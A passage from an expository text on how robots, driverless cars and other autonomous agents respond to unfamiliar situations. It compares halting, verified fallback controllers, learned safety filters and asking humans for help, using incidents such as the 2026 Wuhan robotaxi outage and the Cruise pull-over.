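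An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings need forward speed to hold it up. A drone with rotors can hover, but only while its motors run, so its halt lasts only as long as its battery, and a category 0 stop makes it crash. To hold an aircraft in its current state, the agent must keep flying it, using the model that has just failed.

The risk of halting depends heavily on how long the wait lasts. Suppose a car stopped in a live lane has a 0.1% chance of being hit each minute (an invented figure). If that chance stays the same, the probability of a collision within t minutes is 1 − e^(−0.001t), which is 0.5% for five minutes and 11% for two hours. A designer who assumes that help arrives in five minutes may rightly judge the stop acceptable, but the same stop may be a bad idea when help takes two hours.

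Halting appeals to designers partly because it seems to leave the agent free to cross, take the detour or ask later. Those options remain only if stopping preserves them, and the argument for free information in the corridor relied on the same condition. A drone hovering over a lake with a falling battery can reach fewer landing places the longer it waits.

### Halting in the middle of a plan

An agent that halts partway through a plan may stop in a state that is worse than either the start or the goal. The start is usually safe because the agent was already there, and the goal is usually safe because somebody chose it. The states in between are in the plan only as steps toward the goal.

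A household robot might have to light an old gas heater with no automatic cut-off. Its plan has two steps. The first is to open the valve, which must be shut beforehand, and this makes gas flow. The second is to light the burner, which requires flowing gas and produces a flame that burns the gas as it comes out. At the start there is no gas in the room, and at the goal there is a steady flame. Between the steps, unburnt gas flows into the room, which is a hazard until the robot lights the burner.

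Suppose the heater has a new igniter that the robot has never seen. The robot opens the valve and tries the igniter, but the spark it predicted doesn't come. It detects the novelty and halts, leaving the valve open. If gas flows at half a cubic metre an hour into a closed room of 30 cubic metres, after three hours its average concentration reaches 5%, at which natural gas can explode. Near the heater, it reaches 5% much sooner. Pressing the igniter repeatedly is hardly better than halting, since a late spark may set off the gas that has gathered.

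The robot should shut the valve. This is an action, so it is not strictly a halt, and the robot has to assume that the valve still works as it did a few seconds earlier. A stop routine that freezes every motor would prevent the robot from closing it.

A better plan is to start the igniter first and open the valve only when the robot detects a spark. If the igniter is unfamiliar, the robot detects this while the gas is still off, so it can halt for any length of time. Both plans have two steps and reach the same goal, so a planner that counts only steps would rank them equally.

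Designers can look for such states in advance. A STRIPS-style planner predicts which facts will hold after each step, and a program could check those facts against a rule such as "never stand still with the gas on and no flame". The check works only if the model includes a fact for unburnt gas, just as the planner in Klassen and colleagues' truck example needed facts about oil. A novelty can also make a state dangerous even though it was harmless when the designers checked it.

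Many driving plans are safe only if the car completes them. A car that drives onto railway tracks, for example, must also drive off them. The same is true of crossing an intersection or changing lanes, though the danger is usually smaller.

### Robotaxis that stopped

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go driverless taxis, operated by the internet company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" after a preliminary investigation. The case is therefore evidence of the problems that stopping can cause, not of how a car responds to novelty.

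Some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw a message on the screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was on its way and eventually got out without help. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, citing Reuters, reports that passengers in other cars could also open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported waits of almost two hours, according to HotNews.ro's *Zeci de robotaxiuri s-au oprit în mijlocul drumului într-un oraș din China* (2026).

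The police reported no injuries, but *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports several rear-end collisions by drivers who couldn't avoid the stationary cars. According to the article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's remote computers, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that made them stop where they were. The police have not confirmed this explanation, and Baidu had still not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If the explanation is right, the routine reduces risk only where it is safe for a car to stop, and it isn't safe on a ring road. The 凤凰网科技 article also reports that a draft national standard would require a driverless car to find a reasonable course of action by itself when it loses contact.

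The number of stopped cars made the problem worse. A plan to send staff within five minutes may work when one car in a thousand stops, but not when one cause stops a hundred at once. Ten crews that need 20 minutes for each car would reach the last of them after three hours. A novelty can also stop many cars at once, because cars that run the same software will tend to flag the same unfamiliar sights.

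Restarting the service took far longer than moving the cars. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles and that Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended during the investigation. FintecDaily reports that residents could again call a car in some outlying districts from August.

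A different kind of stoppage happened in San Francisco on the Fourth of July weekend of 2026. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, apparently ran out of battery while idling in traffic after the fireworks. Some stood in lines along the road and others in the middle of intersections crowded with pedestrians. Waymo's employees and local authorities, mainly the fire department, took several hours to get through the jam and clear the cars. Trock relies on news reports and social media, so the number of cars and the exact fault are uncertain.

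Here the cars began by waiting harmlessly in a queue with everyone else. But a waiting electric car still uses energy to run its computers and sensors and keep passengers comfortable. Once its battery was empty, a car that could have moved off with the traffic blocked the road until others removed it. This harmed other drivers and took firefighters away from more important work that night. A comparison of expected values that includes only the trip and the vehicle omits the effects on these people. Waymo cars had also blocked streets in the city during a power cut the previous December.

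### Robotaxis that drove on

Two cases of the opposite mistake happened the same weekend. A man was launching small fireworks into the street, and a Waymo car with a passenger drove over one and caught fire. The passenger got out unhurt. Trock reports that a second car, with nobody inside, caught fire in a similar way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted on more serious cases when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. A DMV spokesman said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 5 November, three cars had driven into such a zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate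 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. An officer reportedly had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* together report that it paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite those corrections. The DMV will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states as well. It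 stresses that the Route 101 cases involved no injuries or collisions. On 20 November it issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs the traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the remedy is a software update.

The cars in these cases may have failed to detect novelty, rather than detected it and driven on. CBS News describes the June recall as a response to software that failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, and a car that recognises nothing unusual has no novelty flag to respond to. In the traffic break, the car must have detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to get round them, but it seems to have treated them as slow traffic. In either case, a rule to halt at every novelty flag would have helped only if the software had raised one.

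Waymo could make its detectors more sensitive, but its cars would then stop unnecessarily more often. Suppose halting loses H, whether or not the road ahead is closed, and driving into a closed road loses D. Halting is better when the probability that the road is closed exceeds H/D. To use invented numbers, if D is 500 and the car can stop safely at the roadside for a loss of 5, it should halt when that probability is above 1%. If it can only stop in the middle lane, for a loss of 50, the threshold rises to 10%. A car that can first manoeuvre to a safer stopping place should therefore halt at a lower probability. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 has one false alarm a week, the fleet makes about 140 needless stops a day.

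Halting would not have been the right response in all these places either. In a traffic break, human drivers slow down and stay behind the police. A car that stops inside a construction zone is standing among workers and machinery. Under California's new rules for driverless cars, emergency officials can direct a company to have its fleet leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. As Sierra Daily News reports, a car already inside the area must drive out, so one that halts there because it can't interpret the scene violates the order.

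## Reverting to a safe fallback

A driverless car that has entered a construction zone has to drive out, and a drone with a low battery has to land. Such cases call for a fallback. The agent must be able to carry out the fallback from the state it is in when it detects the novelty, and the fallback must still work despite the novelty. The delivery robot's detour easily meets both conditions, because the robot sees the dark patch from a few metres away while standing on familiar tiles. A faster machine has less room to react, so its designers have to work out how late it can switch to the fallback.

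### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for switching in time is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor. The capable controller performs well but has not been shown to be safe. The other is simple enough to verify and is meant to keep the system out of danger. The monitor selects which one controls the system. It can return control to the capable controller once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

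The fallback controller may be as simple as a predefined manoeuvre. Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy all the safety limits now, from recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system within those limits forever. The monitor leaves the capable controller in charge only if every state the system may reach before the next check is recoverable. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

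If the system starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it in one, whatever the capable controller outputs. If the monitor keeps the capable controller, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked all the possibilities. If the monitor switches, the next state is recoverable because the simple controller never takes the system out of the recoverable set. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

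The argument holds only if the monitor and the simple controller run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system underneath them can make the whole machine unsafe. The argument also requires the right recoverable set, which designers usually have to approximate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this approximation limits how good the switching rule can be. The monitor interrupts the capable controller unnecessarily if the set is too small and switches too late if it is too large.

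### Braking on a floor that has changed

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 2 m/s towards a trolley that blocks the corridor. The fallback is to brake, which on dry tiles slows the robot by 2 m/s every second. A robot moving at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so from 2 m/s it needs 1 metre. The recoverable states are those in which the trolley is at least that far away.

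The monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and between checks the capable controller could accelerate the robot at up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the robot covers 0.42 metres before the next check, reaches 2.2 m/s, and needs another 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the capable controller in charge only while the trolley is at least 1.63 metres away. At 1.5 metres, it switches to the fallback, and the robot stops half a metre short of the trolley.

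Suppose the floor is wet and braking slows the robot by only 0.5 m/s every second. The stopping distance from 2 m/s rises to 4 metres. The monitor still uses the old recoverable set, so it again switches at 1.5 metres, and the robot hits the trolley at about 1.6 m/s even though the software followed the rule exactly. At 2 m/s, every position between 1 and 4 metres from the trolley is in the old set but not in the true one.

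A novelty flag is therefore a reason to doubt the monitor as well as the planner, unless designers computed the recoverable set from dynamics that the novelty doesn't change. They could compute the set for the slipperiest floor they consider plausible. The robot would then need 5.26 metres of clear floor to keep driving at 2 m/s, and at 1.5 metres from the trolley it could drive at only about 0.94 m/s, compared with 1.9 m/s under the old set. The drawback of this worst-case planning is that the same limits would apply on dry tiles.

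### Keeping a way out open

The robot in the braking example can always see the trolley, but many machines lose sight of their surroundings when something unfamiliar happens, because a neural network that interprets their camera images stops working properly. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a fallback for this case in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

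Their controller makes two plans at every step. The nominal plan pursues the task using the network's estimates. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as a drone's own speed and tilt. It must end in a recovery set, which is a set of states where the machine can stay safe using those measurements alone. A drone standing in a field with its motors off is in such a state because it no longer needs to see obstacles.

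Both plans must begin with the same action. If the alarm sounds after that action, the machine has already completed the first step of a valid fallback plan and can continue with the second. If there is no alarm, the controller makes two new plans. It never takes an action without a fallback plan, even when a more direct route to the goal exists.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that has to cross a road and may land on either side but not on the road. The drone first keeps a landing place on the near side within reach and slows down. It crosses only when it has found a plan that would take it to the far side if its vision failed. With a comparison controller that looks for a landing plan only after its vision fails, the drone lands on the road.

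They also tested the method on an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a realistic flight simulator. They had trained the vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, and rain, snow or darkness could make its estimates useless. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs to calibrate the alarm and another 900 to test the system. With the risk limit set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which the alarm sounded, the aircraft would have failed without the fallback.

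The machine is guaranteed to stay within its limits for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D. Here δ is the risk the designers accept for the alarm, n is the number of vision failures in the calibration data, and D measures how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration. D is 0 when the two have the same distribution and 1 when they have nothing in common. Sinha and colleagues can set D to 0 by calibrating and testing in the same mixture of weather. For a failure unlike anything in the calibration runs, D may be so large that the lower bound is zero or less. The fallback plan may still work, but nobody has bounded the chance that the alarm comes in time.

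The method also rules out tasks without a continuous chain of escape routes. If the road were too wide for the drone to keep a landing place within reach, the controller would never let it cross, although a drone with working vision could. Once the fallback starts, the framework has no way to return to the task, even after a false alarm.

### Safety filters that learn what is recoverable

Designers can calculate a braking distance, but they can't easily write down the states from which a robot arm can still keep a tower of blocks from falling. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, proposed learning the recoverable set from camera data. The robot first learns a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts how the latent changes after each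 action. A second network learns to recognise failures in the latent. The robot then practises inside the world model to learn a fallback policy and a value for each latent, which measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can. If the value is negative, the robot can no longer avoid failure.

At run time, the filter predicts the next latent from the action that the task controller proposes. If that latent's value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy. This is the Simplex rule with a learned set, which can only be as accurate as the world model it is based on.

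The latent state may lack information the filter needs. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter meant to lift the pan before it overheated. A filter trained only on ordinary colour images failed to lift it in time in 17 of 20 trials, while one also trained on infrared images always succeeded.

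The world model may also make confident predictions about situations it has never seen. In an example from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area absent from the training data, and the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore trains several prediction networks and measures how much they disagree. It treats strong disagreement as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar states as well as known dangers.

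They tested it on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Task completed safely | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% |

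UNISafe halves the failures compared with no filter and also completes more tasks, but the gain in completed tasks is easily lost. In the last row, where the measure of unfamiliarity also responds to random events, failures fall by another two percentage points, but more than a quarter of the attempts time out. Seo and colleagues' statistical guarantee limits only how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, and doesn't cover the filter as a whole. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation.

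The networks can also all make similar wrong predictions. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a "slippery" zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Existing filters, including UNISafe, let the car hit an obstacle. Disagreement among UNISafe's networks stayed low inside the zone because nothing in their training had led them to make different predictions there.

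Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of states around the next predicted one and uses the lowest safety value among them. In the slippery zone the error rises sharply, so the fallback starts earlier and the car steers clear. They also made 480 runs with a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they fed the world model outdated camera images, their filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter.

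This is closer to what a fallback needs after novelty, but the filter can react only to errors that the robot has already observed. Cao and Bansal describe it as reactive and without formal safety guarantees. Their car's speed changes as soon as it enters the zone, so the error shows up immediately. But a robot rolling steadily over a wet floor moves much as it would on a dry one, and the prediction error appears only when it brakes, when it is already using the fallback.

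### How much a filter refuses

A filter could prevent every accident by refusing every action, so its failure rate means little without the number of safe actions it blocks. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three filters, each set to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. In the simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The fallback is to brake, and an action counts as unsafe if the ball touches something during the pushes or the braking that follows.

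The first filter uses the planner's latent, the second uses a latent trained jointly for planning and safety, and the third uses a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. In tests on recorded actions, the filters reject 30%, 32% and 16% of the safe actions, respectively. Without a filter, the planner reaches 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all its runs end in a collision. It reaches only 39% of the reachable goals with the first filter and 32% with the second. With the third, it still reaches 72%, and only 7% of all runs end in a collision.

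The difference comes from the block, which is visible in the camera images but missing from the planner's latent. The first filter therefore can't distinguish a push into the block from the same push in an empty passage, so it must accept both or refuse both. Mootz and colleagues prove more generally that if a filter makes one decision for each group of similar situations and accepts no unsafe action in the data, it must refuse every safe action grouped with an unsafe one.

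The first filter accepts 1.8% of unsafe actions overall, as intended, but 15% of those that are unsafe because of the block. The 15% figure seems more worrying for novelty, since a new hazard is often the feature that an old latent leaves out. However, the evidence comes from one simulated maze, and the filters were calibrated on random actions instead of the planner's own.

### Planning only with what has worked

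A safety filter lets the capable controller act until the controller gets too close to danger. A planner can instead be cautious from the start and use only actions for which it has good evidence. After detecting novelty, an agent could fall back on a model restricted to those actions and keep working on its task.

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, took this approach for planners that are not given the preconditions or effects of their actions, only records of past plans. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it so that what the planner learns about one truck or package applies to the others. The algorithm starts with every possible fact about the objects involved as a precondition of an action, including contradictory ones, and with no effects. It then goes through the records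 and keeps as preconditions only the facts that were true before every successful use of the action. It adds to the effects any fact that became true during the action.

Plans made with this model can't fail as long as the assumptions hold. A real precondition was true before every successful use, so the algorithm never deletes it. The algorithm can miss a real effect only if the fact was already true before every successful use. That fact then remains among the preconditions, so it is true both before and after the action. Juba and colleagues also prove that no other safe model consistent with the same records allows more plans.

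The planner gives up every task that needs an action in circumstances outside the records. For example, if all the recorded packages were loaded onto refrigerated trucks, the model lists refrigeration as a condition for loading, and the planner finds no plan when only an ordinary truck is available, even though loading it would work. More records remove such accidental conditions. In a small example with a truck, a package and three locations, Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 recorded plans are enough for 95% confidence that the planner will miss at most 5% of solvable problems of the same kind. In their experiments on twelve standard planning domains, the algorithm learned the real model from two records or fewer.

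These results assume that actions have fixed effects, that the agent observes every relevant fact and that the records come from the world in which it now acts. Novelty violates the last assumption. In the corridor, the robot's behavior depends on whether its records include the type of floor. If they do, the model requires tile or carpet (learned separately for each), because all the successful drives were over one of those, and the robot takes the detour. If they don't, the model allows the robot to drive straight onto the patch.

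A safe action model does not protect against actions that succeed but do harm, such as crossing wet varnish. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with an agent that treats its reward function as evidence of what the designers wanted in the environments they had in mind. In the main example, the designers think of grass, dirt paths and a target, but the robot later encounters lava. They would have written the same reward function whether they considered lava harmless or disastrous, so it provides no evidence about lava. The agent samples several reward functions that fit the evidence and scores each route by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. It then takes the route with the highest score, which goes around the lava.

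The same rule makes the agent avoid unfamiliar terrain that is harmless or even useful. Suppose three equally probable reward functions fit what the delivery robot's designers wrote, and a delivery across the patch is worth 10, 10 and 4 under them. The average is 8, which is better than the detour's 6, but the cautious planner compares the worst case of 4 with 6 and takes the detour. The method also doesn't protect the robot if its sensors don't distinguish the new surface from an old one, or if every reward function the planner considers assigns the surface too high a value.

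A planner can also penalize plans that pass through unfamiliar states without ruling those plans out. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a network to reproduce the states in a world model's training data. The network reproduces unfamiliar states badly, so its error shows how far a predicted state is from that data. The planner adds up these errors along each candidate plan, multiplies the sum by a weight and adds the result to the plan's final distance from the goal.

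In simulated tasks, penalizing unseen states reduced the average distance from the target shape from 9.2 to 5.4 for a piece of cloth and from 1.39 to 1.01 for a rope. For a pile of small particles the improvement was slight, from 0.39 to 0.36. These averages cover only five scenes per task and use the penalty weight that worked best for each, so they probably overstate the benefit. At higher weights the rope result got worse again. The method offers no guarantees, and Jing and Boularias acknowledge that it is biased against unseen states. If the goal can only be reached through such states, a heavy enough penalty makes the planner choose a plan that falls short of it. A penalty also gives little guidance when the agent is already somewhere unfamiliar and every available plan scores badly.

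### Spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft have used this kind of fallback for decades. When the onboard software detects a fault that it can't correct, the spacecraft stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. In this safe mode it has power and a radio link, and in most phases of a mission there is nothing nearby to hit. Unlike a car on a ring road, it can therefore wait for a long time.

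An agent that reverts to a safe fallback mainly loses time. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter went into safe mode four times in 2009. After the fourth time, in late August, controllers kept it there until December while engineers worked on a software fix. That was an unusually bad year, but even one safe-mode event can take away weeks of observing time.

A much shorter interruption can matter more if it comes at the wrong moment. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its only flight past Pluto, NASA's New Horizons went into safe mode because of a timing flaw in its commands. Controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so each exchange took nine hours, and normal scientific work resumed only on 7 July. NASA said that the lost observations did not affect the mission's main objectives. If the spacecraft had spent three days in safe mode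 during the flyby, it would have missed most of what it had travelled nine years to observe. For the flyby, the mission therefore used a different setting, in which the spacecraft would try to recover by itself and continue with its timetable.

### The Cruise pull-over

When a driverless car falls back, it usually tries to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not complete its trip. The car may stop in its lane or pull over first. Pulling over is often better, as the stopped taxis in Wuhan showed, but a car that has already stopped must move again to do so.

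On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h), according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

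In its November recall filing for 950 cars, Cruise told the federal road-safety regulator that the software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The car therefore pulled out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side impact. Because the software's description of the scene didn't include a person under the car, moving to the roadside appeared safer than staying in the lane.

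Unlike in the braking example, the taxi was already stationary when it made this mistake, so it had time to wait. Staying put also depended on far fewer assumptions than driving off. To move as a fallback, a car needs evidence that the space around and beneath it is clear, and a collision is a strong reason to doubt that evidence. Cruise updated its software to keep the car stationary after this kind of collision.

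## Asking a human

The Cruise taxi pulled over because its software lacked one fact that a bystander could have supplied, which was that a person was lying under the car. People often know things that an agent's model leaves out, and an agent that asks them can use that knowledge without testing anything itself. But the agent needs someone who is available, understands the question and answers correctly, and it has to wait somewhere safe for the answer.

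### Facts, permission and actions

The delivery robot in front of the dark patch can ask the caretaker for a fact, for permission or for an action.

| Request | What the robot sends | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A picture and a question, such as whether the floor is slippery | The model's description of the world |
| Permission | The action it proposes, ideally with the effects it predicts | The set of actions it may take |
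| Action | A description of the situation | What happens next, and perhaps what the robot does in similar places later |

If the caretaker replies that the floor is slippery, the robot can plan again after changing one entry, because its model already includes slipperiness. If the robot instead asks what the patch is, the answer may be "varnish", which a planner without that term can't use unless the caretaker also explains what happens when a robot drives over it. A yes-or-no question gets a usable answer, but only about something the designers thought of. The caretaker could truthfully say that the varnished floor isn't slippery, and the robot would then drive across and leave tracks.

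Asking permission avoids this accident, because the caretaker knows about the varnish and says no. However, the robot's predictions stay the same, so it may ask again at the next varnished floor. A yes is ambiguous, since it could mean this parcel or every parcel from now on. The caretaker also has to know what he is allowing, because he may let a heavy robot cross if he thinks it is light.

When the robot asks for an action, the caretaker may carry the parcel himself, which completes the delivery but teaches the robot nothing. He may instead steer the robot down the longer route, and the robot can store that choice with the situation and repeat it in similar ones. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to prefer asking for an action to asking for permission. A person may fail to recognise the danger in something a machine proposes, even if they would never do it themselves because it is too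 complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them.

While it waits, the robot can halt or do something useful that doesn't depend on the answer, such as starting down the longer route. A drone with one minute of battery left can't wait two minutes for a person to answer. Every query therefore needs a time limit and a plan for what to do if nobody answers in time.

### Choosing which permissions to request

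If a household robot asked permission for almost everything it touched, its owner would soon stop using it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how an agent can learn what it most needs to know by asking about only a few things. The agent knows how the world responds to its actions but not which changes its user would mind. It sorts the features of the world into free ones, which it may change, locked ones, which it must not change, and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

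In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The shortest path crosses a clean carpet. The robot could also go round through an open doorway, push one of two boxes aside and open a second door. The slowest route avoids the boxes but still uses the second door. The user might object to a dirty carpet, an open door or a moved box, since the boxes may contain something fragile.

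The agent works out which features are worth asking about. It plans as if all the unknown features were free, and the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans with the carpet locked. The new plan moves a box and opens the second door, so these are relevant too. The agent keeps locking different combinations of relevant features until its plans change no other unknown features. None of the plans touch the third box or the third door, because no answer from the user would make that worthwhile. A shortcut in the algorithm lets the agent skip 11 of the 16 combinations in this example.

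The agent may then ask the user one question, about at most k features. It has no probabilities for the answers, so it compares questions by their worst case. A question's maximum regret is the largest amount by which another question of the same size could have helped more, under any circumstances. The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the delivery robot may ask the caretaker about only one feature. The longer route, which it already has permission to use, is worth 6. Crossing the patch is worth 10, and a shortcut through a glass door is worth 8. If the robot asks about the patch, the worst case is that the caretaker forbids it but would have allowed the door. The robot then gets 6 instead of 8, a regret of 2. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that he forbids it but would have allowed the patch, a regret of 4. To minimize its worst-case regret,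 the robot should ask about the patch. A route worth 9 that required both opening a kitchen door and moving a chair wouldn't affect the choice, because the robot would need permission for both.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 simulated grids, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and scaled much better as k grew. A simpler greedy rule did nearly as well for short questions but fell behind when the agent could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets. The greedy rule selects questions that would help most if the answers were favourable. In a version with doors, an agent using this rule asks whether it may open a door and whether it may leave that door open. An agent using the minimax method asks about the door and the carpet instead, because closing a door takes only one extra step.

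The method assumes that the agent already has a permitted plan and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up, covers an agent that starts without one. The agent chooses its queries to minimize the average number needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

After novelty, the method's weak point is its assumption that the agent can predict every effect of its actions. If a robot's model has no feature for tracks in varnish, the robot believes that crossing the patch changes only its own location. It knows its location is free to change, so it has nothing to ask about. The method is good at limiting the number of questions, but the agent can ask only about features in its model. A poorly chosen question can't make the agent's plan less safe, because the plan still changes only features the agent knows are free to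 change.

### Asking when several options remain

Some robots plan with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Such a model can propose sensible steps in many situations, but it can also propose wrong ones with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a system that decides when such a robot should ask a human.

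Suppose a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1, and KnowNo discards those with low scores. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a human to choose.

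The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into sets of options with a known error rate. Ren and colleagues collect 400 scenarios and label the right option in each. In the simplest version of the method, to keep the right option in at least 85% of new scenarios, they rank the 400 scores the model gave to the right options and set the threshold at the 341st highest. Suppose this score is 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.8 and the metal one 0.1, only the plastic bowl meets the threshold, so the robot uses it. If they score 0.5 and 0.4, both meet it, so the robot asks which to use.

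If a new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, the score of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks in the top 341 is therefore just over 85%. This holds even if the model's scores aren't accurate probabilities. With a poor model, more options remain, so the robot asks more often.

In plans with several steps, the robot's first action affects what it sees next, so KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences of steps, using the lowest score in each. In tests with simulated and real robots, it reached the intended success rates with 10–24% less human help than the comparison methods.

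The ranking argument fails when a scenario is novel, and the robot may then be most confident when it should ask. Suppose someone buys a white bowl with a metallic glaze, and nothing like it was in the 400 scenarios. The language model gives microwaving the white bowl a score of 0.9, only this option remains, and the robot starts the microwave without asking. The 85% doesn't apply to this bowl, because the new scenario doesn't come from the same source as the old ones.

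Adding unfamiliar objects to the calibration scenarios helps less than one might expect, because the guarantee is an average over all scenarios. If one scenario in ten involves an unfamiliar object, the robot could fail in all of those and still reach 85% overall by succeeding in just over 94% of the rest.

### Learning from a mentor

Zhang and colleagues' agent and KnowNo decide what to ask, but neither is guaranteed to need less help over time. Plaut and colleagues prove such a guarantee for an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. An agent with a mentor can also get around the Heaven or Hell problem, because it can learn which action leads to Heaven without trying either one.

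Their agent has a default learner, an ordinary learning program that tries to predict the mentor's actions and would do well if no mistake were fatal. The state of the world is a list of n numbers. At each step, the default learner proposes an action, and the agent searches its memory for the most similar state in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. If that state is within a set distance of the current one, the agent takes the proposed action. If it is further away or no such state exists, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it. On a small random share of steps, the agent also uses the mentor's answer to correct the default learner.

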